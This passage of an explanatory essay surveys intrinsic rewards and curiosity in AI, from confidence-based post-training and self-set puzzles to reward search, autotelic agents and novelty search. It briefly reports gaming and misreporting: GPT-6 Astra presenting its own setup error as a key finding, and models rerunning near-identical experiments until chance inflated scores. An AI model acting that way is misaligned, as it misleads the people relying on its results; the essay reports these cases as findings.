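Patel objected that a model working on a maths problem often notices that an approach is failing and starts again, and that models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers mathematics a special case, closer to planning, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions by trying them. *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* (yuanxue, 2025) similarly points out that next-token prediction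 defines pre-training, while modern post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation "short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. This doesn't quite answer Sutton, because the training text continues in the same way whether the model guesses well or badly, so pre-training never rewards the model for influencing what comes next. In post-training, the model's output does affect what comes next, because the first lines of a proof determine which later lines will work. Sutton's objection is therefore much stronger against pre-training alone than against the models people now use.

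The argument is also partly about words. Pre-training has an objective in that it has a written loss, but Sutton argues that this loss doesn't give the model a goal in the world. The agent Sutton proposes would also learn a model of the world by prediction, without using reward. Its reward function could be anything, such as winning at chess, but Sutton would add a component for increasing its understanding of its environment, as "sort of an intrinsic motivation".

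Sutton wants that agent to keep learning throughout its life. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and both researchers argue that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers some support, describing a test built on a complex board game in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience. But a model that stops learning after training would have this weakness with or without a reward for curiosity.

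Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also doubts that next-token prediction leads to general intelligence, and proposes building a goal into the machine. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his design, which he later called objective-driven AI. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible action sequences, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. One part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, measures something like discomfort. The designer sets it, and learning can't change it. The other part comes from a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for costs that would arise after its plan ends. A drive to experience new situations could be one term in the intrinsic cost.

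A person still has to write that cost, and Cisneros's walking robot showed how hard it is to specify even a simple purpose. If the designer gets the cost wrong, the agent can't correct it by learning. Like a language model, LeCun's world model learns by lowering a fixed prediction loss, but it predicts an abstract description that can leave out unpredictable details, much as Pathak and colleagues' encoder left out the leaves. LeCun therefore disagrees with the builders of language models mainly about what to predict and how to choose actions.

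### Confidence as the only reward

Some researchers have tried to replace the answer key in post-training with a reward that the model computes for itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence. Their method, Intuitor, is the same as GRPO except that each answer's reward is its self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability:

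self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each has a probability of 25%, 0.43 if one has 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that models tend to be less confident on difficult problems, so a model might become more confident by reasoning more carefully.

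They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 maths problems:

| Reward | Maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
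| Confidence | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on maths, and better on code, even though the training problems contained no code. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths. Before this training it had mostly produced repetitive text, so it very probably already had a good deal of arithmetic ability that its answers didn't show. Zhao and colleagues take their results as evidence that pre-trained models have more latent ability than people had recognised.

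A reward for confidence is almost the opposite of a reward for curiosity. Schmidhuber's early agent earned most where its predictions were poor, while Intuitor earns most where the model is already sure. The formula for the training objective helps to show where such a reward leads. Zhao and colleagues maximise the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. For a reward that stays fixed during training, the solution is

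new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and receives a reward of 1 for its most common answer and 0 for the other. With β = 0.5, the probability of A rises to about 92%. This improves the model if A is correct. If B is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 8%, whereas a reward based on an answer key would have raised it to 83%. Neither reward can raise the probability of an answer the model never gives, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

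He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this effect sharpening. They found that it underlies rewards for both confidence and agreement between answers. This training amplifies what the model already prefers, which helps if the model tends to be right when it is confident. In their experiments, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed with every such method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the initial model than on the details of the method. The exception was training on small sets of problems, which avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues therefore still recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems while it is in use.

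Later work suggests that collapse isn't inevitable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces it to how learning on one problem affects the model's answers to others. Collapse begins abruptly above a critical number of problems, which fits the finding that small sets are safe, and models that are confident from the start never collapse, even in much longer training. Keeping the model from favouring one answer across all problems doesn't remove the instability, which appears in another form. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether average self-certainty can sustain improvement. Its method compares confidence at different levels and between answers to the same problem, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. These papers help explain when a model can safely learn from its own confidence, but they don't show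 that confidence gives it any information about a subject it has never encountered.

### Problems of its own making

A model that sets its own problems comes closer to a curious agent, because it chooses what to practise on. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one language model both proposes and solves small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will print. Running the program checks the answer. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate on the puzzle, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts gives the proposer 7/8, and one that is always solved gives it 0.

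This raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score by about 5 percentage points on code and 15 on maths, without any training problems written by people. The model had already been pre-trained on human text and code, so it wasn't learning from scratch.

Giving no reward for impossible puzzles deals with the simplest form of the noisy TV problem, but the reward still depends on difficulty rather than progress. If a puzzle asks for one pseudo-random bit, a solver that guesses will succeed half the time, and the proposer can keep earning a reward of 1/2 for such puzzles indefinitely. R-Zero, described in a survey by He and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It gives its highest reward when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and an ambiguous question could meet that condition even if it has no correct answer. In CPMobius, another system in the survey, the proposer's reward depends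 on the change in the solver's performance, which is close to Schmidhuber's learning progress.

The source of the solver's reward also matters. R-Zero's solver learns from its own most common answer, so sharpening limits it just as it limits the other methods. Running code, however, can show that the model's answer is wrong. He and colleagues found early evidence that methods that use such checks avoid this limit, since checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. In their test, a model that learned from checking its answers kept improving without collapsing.

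Other methods bring intrinsic rewards into prediction itself. In one of them, RLP, a model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and its reward is the information that the reasoning adds. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 1/8 to 1/2, it saves 2 bits. This resembles compression progress, but the saving comes from thinking longer about a text that someone else chose, and the model can get the reward without learning anything lasting.

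Researchers have also used curiosity bonuses of the older kind to train language models. *CDE* (2025), by Runpeng Dai and colleagues, adds a bonus to the usual reward for correct answers. The bonus is larger when the model assigns its answer a low probability, or when several estimates of the future reward differ. It raised scores by about 3 points on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The gain is useful, but most of the model's ability came from pre-training and ordinary rewards.

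### Choosing what to investigate

If people have been supplying the curiosity, models should be better at solving problems people give them than at choosing what to investigate. Recent evidence mostly fits this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's staff attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. The staff also thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions, although one researcher wasn't at all sure this advantage would last.

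Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on work that its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models in the first round did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in the next round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

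Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger study that gave agents more freedom: 936 agents each chose their own hypotheses and methods within broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity, but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

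Anthropic noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged to be "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Rewarding a learner for compression progress would at least give it an incentive to distinguish a new regularity from a minor variation on an old one.

But none of these studies trained the same model with and without such a reward, and there are other plausible explanations. One is that ordinary post-training has far fewer examples of good questions to reward, because a program can check a proof within minutes, while it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Limited skill at carrying out experiments is also part of the problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent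 a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still couldn't match its improvement, so knowing which idea to pursue wasn't enough.

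## Where could a learner's own goals come from?

Researchers wrote the formulas for nearly all the intrinsic rewards described so far, from compression progress to a language model's confidence. They have also tried searching for rewards automatically, training a neural network to produce them, letting the agent pick its own goals, and asking a language model what people would find interesting.

### Rewards found by search

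Animals eat, but they also play and explore, although neither feeds them or produces offspring directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an evolutionary framework for such drives, now known as the optimal reward problem. It starts from a measure of success, the fitness, which belongs to evolution or to the agent's designer. The agent learns only from a reward function *r*, which can be different. The best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness on average:

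r* = the *r* that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent that learns from *r*, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over lifetimes and environments. Rewarding the agent for fitness itself is one of the options, so the best reward does at least as well as that and may do much better.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated bird that lives for 10,000 steps in a grid of three short corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it. It plans with a model learned from experience, which predicts what happens next using only what the bird observes now. The model therefore keeps no record of which corridors the bird has just found empty, and predicts worms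 where the bird has eaten them before.

Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is an intrinsic reward for doing what it hasn't done lately. It gives 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago.

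| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate almost nothing. Under the best reward, the bird got nearly seven times as much for taking a long-neglected action as for eating a worm, and it ate far more worms.

In another world, food appeared in two boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised hunger less while a box was half open, so the agent learned to find and open the boxes before they held any food and was ready when it came. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating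 is more closely tied to reproductive success than play is, but both are only predictors of it.

A different reward helps because the agent is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Eight steps were always enough to reach food, and with that much planning no reward did better than the one for eating. With no planning, the bird acted randomly whatever the reward. Between these extremes, the extra reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. This agrees with the theory that an ideal planner needs no curiosity bonus and that a bonus substitutes for computation.

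The best substitute sometimes steers a learner away from what it can't predict. Another of their worlds had a dark room in the middle, where the bird couldn't tell two locations apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, the bird kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward combined a small bonus for novelty with a heavy penalty for places where the bird's model kept making errors. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate over six times as much. A curious agent, rewarded for prediction error, would have been drawn to the dark room.

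Researchers specified the fitness function in all these searches. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates birth and death instead. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. Where food was scarcer or moved periodically, agents evolved smaller rewards for movement, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. An evolved reward thus depends on the conditions in which it evolved and may not suit new ones.

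### Training a network to give the rewards

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only if the functions are simple. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used gradients instead. Their reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's whole history:

1. A new agent starts with random behaviour and learns from the network's rewards alone.
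2. The researchers calculate how a small change in those rewards would have altered the agent's learning, and therefore the task reward it collected over its lifetime.
3. They adjust the network to increase that lifetime total, and start again with a new agent. Only the reward function carries over from one life to the next.

In one set of grid worlds, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each lifetime of 200 episodes. A network with no built-in curiosity learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for going straight back there. The curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues and a bonus based on visit counts both kept encouraging the agent to explore after it had found the goal.

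In another world, the best and worst objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for choosing the current favourite, which made the agent's behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

Unlike a learned policy, a reward function defines what to achieve without specifying how to act. Zheng and colleagues found that their rewards still worked when they reversed the agent's controls, let it move diagonally or gave it a different learning algorithm. A rival method, RL², transfers a policy from one lifetime to the next. It did better in the original worlds because its agents already knew how to move around, but poorly with reversed controls.

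The network improves only because the researchers score each lifetime by the task reward. Gershman explains that such methods need an outside measure, because otherwise the network could give the maximum reward for everything. Because the learned rewards depend on this measure, Gershman doesn't count them as truly the agent's own.

### Gershman's two levels

In Gershman's proposal, an upper level of the agent picks a goal and a lower level pursues it. A goal is a state of the world, such as being at a certain door, and the lower level gets a reward of 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. The true value V of a goal is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it pursues that goal. The agent's estimate of this value, V̂, may be wrong.

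At each step, the prediction error is how much better things look than they did a moment ago:

δ = reward + γ × V̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

The upper level picks the goal with the largest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of these errors over the whole attempt. As with Mittal and Gupta's progress rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

expected prediction error = V − V̂

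where both values refer to the state the agent starts from. The cancellation requires the agent to keep its estimates fixed, or nearly so, while it calculates the errors.

Suppose a robot uses γ = 0.9 and each attempt ends when it reaches the goal. A goal two steps away is then worth 0.9² = 0.81. (The estimates are invented.)

| Goal | True value | Robot's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
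| A door 2 steps away, which it has reached many times | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The top of a ramp 7 steps away, which it is still learning to climb | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The ceiling, which it can't reach | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Gershman's rule picks the ramp, whereas a robot that picked the goal with the highest value would go to the door every time. As the robot practises, its estimate for the ramp rises and the ramp's pull falls. The pull is 0.18 when the estimate reaches 0.30, and zero when the estimate reaches 0.48. By then the robot has learned that the ramp is worth climbing, but climbing it can no longer turn out better than expected.

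When the robot has mastered every goal, it has no reason to pursue any of them. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, α × V + (1 − α) × (V − V̂). With α = 0.1, the mastered door scores 0.08 and the unmastered ramp 0.39, so the robot still learns the ramp first but has a reason to return to the most valuable goals afterwards.

Gershman wants a rule for choosing goals to meet five criteria:

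- It should lead the agent to cover a broad range of goals and not circle among a few.
- It should extend that range efficiently, by favouring achievable goals and moving on soon after the agent achieves them.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent already needs for pursuing goals. Many reinforcement-learning methods already compute prediction errors.
- It should be hard to game by self-deception.
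- It should not depend on awkward choices about how to describe the world, such as whether to include hunger in the description.

Gershman argues that an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. If it treated everything as rewarding, it would expect those rewards and never be pleasantly surprised. If it learned slowly to keep its errors large, it would achieve less value. The second argument seems incomplete, because a robot that already knows the way to the door loses little by leaving its estimate at 0.20, and the door would then keep a pull of 0.61.

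The sign of the error also matters. An agent rewarded for any large error might pursue goals that turn out worse than expected. Gershman's agent avoids disappointment, but it also has a reason to avoid information that would correct an overestimate. Gershman compares this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. This avoidance may make the theory describe people better, but it is a drawback in a learner that is supposed to find its own mistakes.

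The formula also contains the true value, which the agent doesn't know. If it did, its estimate would be right and the difference would be zero. The upper level therefore has to predict which goals will turn out better than the agent estimates, perhaps from how fast the agent has mastered similar ones. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. Researchers still need to test which settings work well and whether the method can handle a very large number of goals.

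### Agents that practise goals of their own

Real agents already use simpler rules to choose goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey "autotelic" agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which set and pursue their own goals, in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Each goal combines a description the agent can act on with a function that measures how well the agent has achieved the goal. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores its own attempt and learns from the result. It can also learn from a failed attempt by treating the outcome as if it had been the goal. For example, a robot that pushed a block right when it meant to push it left can use the attempt as a successful example of pushing right.

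The agents use several rules to choose goals. One favours goals of medium difficulty but, like Absolute Zero's reward for setting puzzles, can get stuck on goals that depend on luck. Another avoids this problem by favouring goals on which the agent is making progress. Some agents multiply progress by the failure rate, so a goal whose success rate has just risen from 20% to 30% scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, while one that has risen from 80% to 90% scores 0.01. These agents also count a fall in the success rate as progress, so they return to skills they are forgetting.

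Colas and colleagues found that engineers usually define both the goals these agents can choose and the reward for each. In a maze, for example, the goals might be all the positions, with rewards based on the distance to the chosen one. Agents that learn their goals from experience can generally aim only for things similar to what they have already seen. IMAGINE is an exception because it forms new goals by recombining words from the descriptions of earlier ones. An agent that knows about red doors and blue boxes could try to find a blue door. This improved exploration and generalisation, although the words still came from descriptions the agent had received.

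Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, object that systems of this kind mostly store whole skills and replay them in similar situations. They would call something interesting if it expands what the agent can build from a small set of basic operations, such as retrieving a memory or comparing two things. With three operations, an agent can form 39 sequences of up to three steps. A fourth operation raises this to 84, while memorising one more finished sequence adds nothing new. The count includes useless combinations as well as useful ones. The paper presents a framework and a proposed training objective, but no working agent.

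### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

An agent that follows learning progress can get stuck on trivial variations. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of rearranging silverware in slightly new ways, which an agent could keep learning to do forever. They argue that every formula for interestingness has had a flaw like this, and propose using a language model to judge what is interesting, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring.

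Their system first weights each task by the agent's recent progress on it. It then describes to a language model what the agent can already do and prompts it to identify which tasks would be interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies that task's weight by 0.001.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were extremely hard. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. If an agent made equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the rest, and chose tasks by learning progress alone, it would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones. If it also used the language model's judgement, and that judgement was always right, it would spend over 99% on them. OMNI did better than choosing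 tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, so the test mainly shows that a language model can recognise a human judgement and that following it helps an agent learn what people wanted it to learn.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model is given similar tasks that earlier agents have mastered or failed, and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes the program for the simulated world, including the reward function. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive whether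 or not the robot succeeded. In principle, the system could create any task that a computer can simulate, but the experiments used one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. Material that teaches a human something may not teach a machine anything, because the two learn differently and have different prior knowledge. A language model also can't inspect its own knowledge to find out what it could learn to compress better. In areas that people haven't explored, it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

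OMNI partly answers the first objection, because it also measures the agent's own progress. If the language model rates a task as interesting but the agent learns nothing from it, the task's weight falls. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If the model rates a task as uninteresting when it would have taught the agent a lot, the agent will practise it a thousand times less often than its progress would justify. The agents that chose their own research topics clustered around minor variations, which also suggests that language models haven't fully learned what people consider new.

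### Who chooses the rule for choosing?

Each of these methods moves the objective up a level. The goals or rewards below it can change, but the rule at the top stays fixed:

| Method | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for rewards (Singh and colleagues) | The agent's reward function | Fitness, such as worms eaten |
| Learned rewards (Zheng and colleagues) | The network that gives rewards | Total task reward over a lifetime |
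| Two levels (Gershman) | The current goal | Expected prediction error |
| Autotelic agents (Colas and colleagues) | The current goal | Usually difficulty, novelty or learning progress |
| OMNI (Zhang and colleagues) | The tasks the agent practises | Learning progress and instructions to a language model |

Even OMNI, which Stanley and Lehman wrote with two others, has an objective in its prompt. The ultimate goal is described in the prompt to the language model as learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible".

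If a rule for choosing goals is itself an objective, its origin also needs explaining, and adding a level that chooses the rule would only raise the same question about the new level. Gershman grants that the two levels of the proposed agent can always be rewritten as one ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In that problem, the agent's current goal is part of the state of the world, picking a goal is an action, and the reward function never changes.

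The advantage of two levels is therefore practical. In a maze with 100 places, any of which could be the goal, the combined problem has 10,000 states, one for each pair of place and goal. Once the upper level has fixed the goal, the lower level has to consider only 100 states. The drawback is that the agent may persist with a bad goal, as people often do. Gershman points out, though, that some persistence can help when many goals compete or rewards are rare.

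The regress shows that an agent can't invent all its objectives from nothing. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an agent can have goals of its own. If that required inventing every objective from nothing, people wouldn't have their own goals either, since evolution shaped what they find rewarding. A reward for touching a coin gives every agent the same goal, but two copies of Gershman's robot with different experience would use the same formula to choose different goals, which its designer wouldn't have to list in advance.

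Whether a goal counts as the agent's own also depends on what we count as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a game-playing system in which one component selects the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward before each episode. Its developers treated that component as a training technique outside the agent. If we instead count it as part of the agent, then Agent57 sets its own goals, even though its code is the same.

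Someone also has to judge whether the rule at the top is a good one. Singh and colleagues could do this by counting worms. An agent that invents its own goals has no such score, and comparing such agents on a list of tasks favours whatever the experimenter thought relevant. Colas and colleagues suggest several partial measures, such as how much of its world the agent has explored, but they think people will ultimately have to set these agents challenges and judge whether the results are interesting.

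## Can a search do better by ignoring its goal?

A learner that picks its own goals still needs a rule for picking them, and that rule is an objective. A more radical proposal is to keep the task but stop using it to guide the search. Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried this on simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives*. In one maze, their search found a solution in almost every run, while a search that aimed for the exit almost always failed.

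### Deceptive objectives

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in. A search that scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject that necessary first step.

Lehman and Stanley use the trap to illustrate a deceptive objective, one where improving the score leads the search away from the solution. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that the solution builds on. An objective rewards only the stepping stones that already score well, and they argue that stepping stones are less likely to score well as the goal becomes more ambitious.

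They use a looser working definition of deception, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not solve it in a reasonable time. (An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats.) This definition also covers problems whose score gives no guidance, such as the door that opens only after 20 correct choices in a row.

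Deception also depends on the search method. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) discusses a classic theorem about worlds with a finite number of states, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If rewards are bounded and discounted, any agent that isn't optimal can be improved by changing what it does in a single state. A method that can calculate the value of every action in every state therefore never gets stuck before it finds an optimal agent. Most interesting worlds are too large for this calculation, and a method that only tests agents similar to its current one can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a better agent exists further away.

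### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the score for doing well with a score for doing something different:

1. The designer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that sums up what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of its final position.
2. The algorithm tests each candidate and records its description.
3. It finds the *k* most similar descriptions in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
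4. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold go into the archive.
5. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation.

As a formula, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours.

Suppose *k* is 3 (the distances are invented). A robot that ends in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. A robot that ends in an empty corridor, 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 12. The second robot is far more likely to reproduce, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. Once other robots have reached the corridor, a robot that ends there has a much lower novelty. The algorithm checks whether a robot has solved the maze only to determine when to stop the search.

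Curiosity bonuses and novelty search both favour the unfamiliar. Curiosity bonuses reward one agent as it learns, while novelty search compares whole candidates after each has finished its trial.

Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to produce more complex behaviour over time. For example, a two-legged robot that is rewarded for travelling far may learn to fall as far forward as it can, which doesn't lead to walking. Under novelty search, falling forward is rewarded only the first few times. Once the robots have tried the various ways of falling over, they have to stay upright to do something new.

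### The maze and the walking robot

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the exit. A neural network turned these readings into movements, and the search had to find a network that could steer the robot through the maze. Goal-directed search scored each network by the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit. Both mazes had dead ends that brought the robot close to the exit. In the hard maze, the robot had to pass through places that would have scored much worse as final positions before it could reach the exit.

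All the searches used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They differed only in how they scored the robots, and one version gave each robot a random score. Runs lasted up to 250,000 tests.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
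| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, compared with 56,334 for goal-directed search. In the hard maze, aiming for the exit was no better than selecting robots at random.

Straight-line distance was a poor objective for this maze. If the score had measured distance along the open route, the dead ends would have scored badly and each step along the way out would have scored better than the last, so the result doesn't show that every objective would have failed. But the designer would have to know the route already to write that score, and nobody knows the route to solving an ambitious problem in advance.

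Lehman and Stanley also evolved networks to control a two-legged robot in a physics simulation. Goal-directed search rewarded the distance travelled in 15 seconds, while novelty search compared robots by their positions at each second. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The longest walks were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for goal-directed search. More than 40% of the goal-directed runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search had a smaller advantage here than in the hard maze, and its results varied more from run to run. It also had more information, since it recorded the robot's position throughout the walk rather than only the distance travelled. Lehman and Stanley reply that a goal-directed score could not have used this information without favouring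 a particular style of walking.

### How much does the behaviour description give away?

Novelty search gives up a fixed score for the task but keeps an objective. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an ordinary maximisation problem, except that the score for the same behaviour changes as the archive grows.

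Knowledge of the task also enters through the behaviour description. In the maze, the description is the robot's final position, which also determines whether the robot has solved the maze. If the description had counted left turns instead, the search would have collected robots with unusual numbers of left turns, and any that found the exit would have done so by luck. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) states that designers have to tailor the description to the problem, using what they know about the system and the task.

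Lehman and Stanley tested how much the hard-maze result depended on how they described each robot's behavior. When they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, for a total of 400 numbers, the search did about as well as before. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Even with only four squares, the search consistently found solutions. It did worst with 16 squares, where it needed 117,107 tests on average, about three times as many as with the original description. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That description treats a robot in a dead end the same as one halfway along the right route if both are equally far from the exit, so the search can miss intermediate steps toward a solution.

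Novelty search thus tolerates descriptions of behaviour that are much too long or too coarse, as long as they distinguish different routes. All the successful descriptions still recorded where the robot was. However, *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites several studies in which novelty search performed poorly because the space of behaviours was vast or included features unrelated to the task.

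Removing the outer walls caused the same problem. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes novelty search as an attempt to explore the space of behaviours uniformly. If the search spreads its robots evenly, its chance of success depends on what fraction of that space counts as a solution. Suppose the area around the exit is 1% of the area a robot can reach. One robot in 100 will then end up there. If removing the walls makes the reachable area 50 times larger, the figure falls to one in 5,000. A robot outside the maze can also be novel by wandering off at a slightly different angle, so it no longer has to learn to avoid walls.

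An even spread of behaviours is still hard to achieve, because a search can only change the networks and most random changes barely affect what the robot does. The gap between 39 successes and 4 for random selection shows how much the archive and the novelty score contribute. Lehman and Stanley add that many different networks lead to the same behaviour, so trying every behaviour takes far less work than trying every network. They also credit NEAT, which tries small networks first and so finds simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

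These replies work best where walls or physics limit what a candidate can do. Lehman and Stanley doubt that novelty search would suit pattern classification, such as recognising faces, because nothing similar limits a classifier's behaviour. A classifier can sort the same photographs wrongly in an enormous number of new ways.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search also has no mechanism for improving a solution after finding it. If two robots end in the same place but one takes half the time, a description based on the final position treats them as equally good. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) similarly notes that novelty search may find rewards but cannot exploit them.

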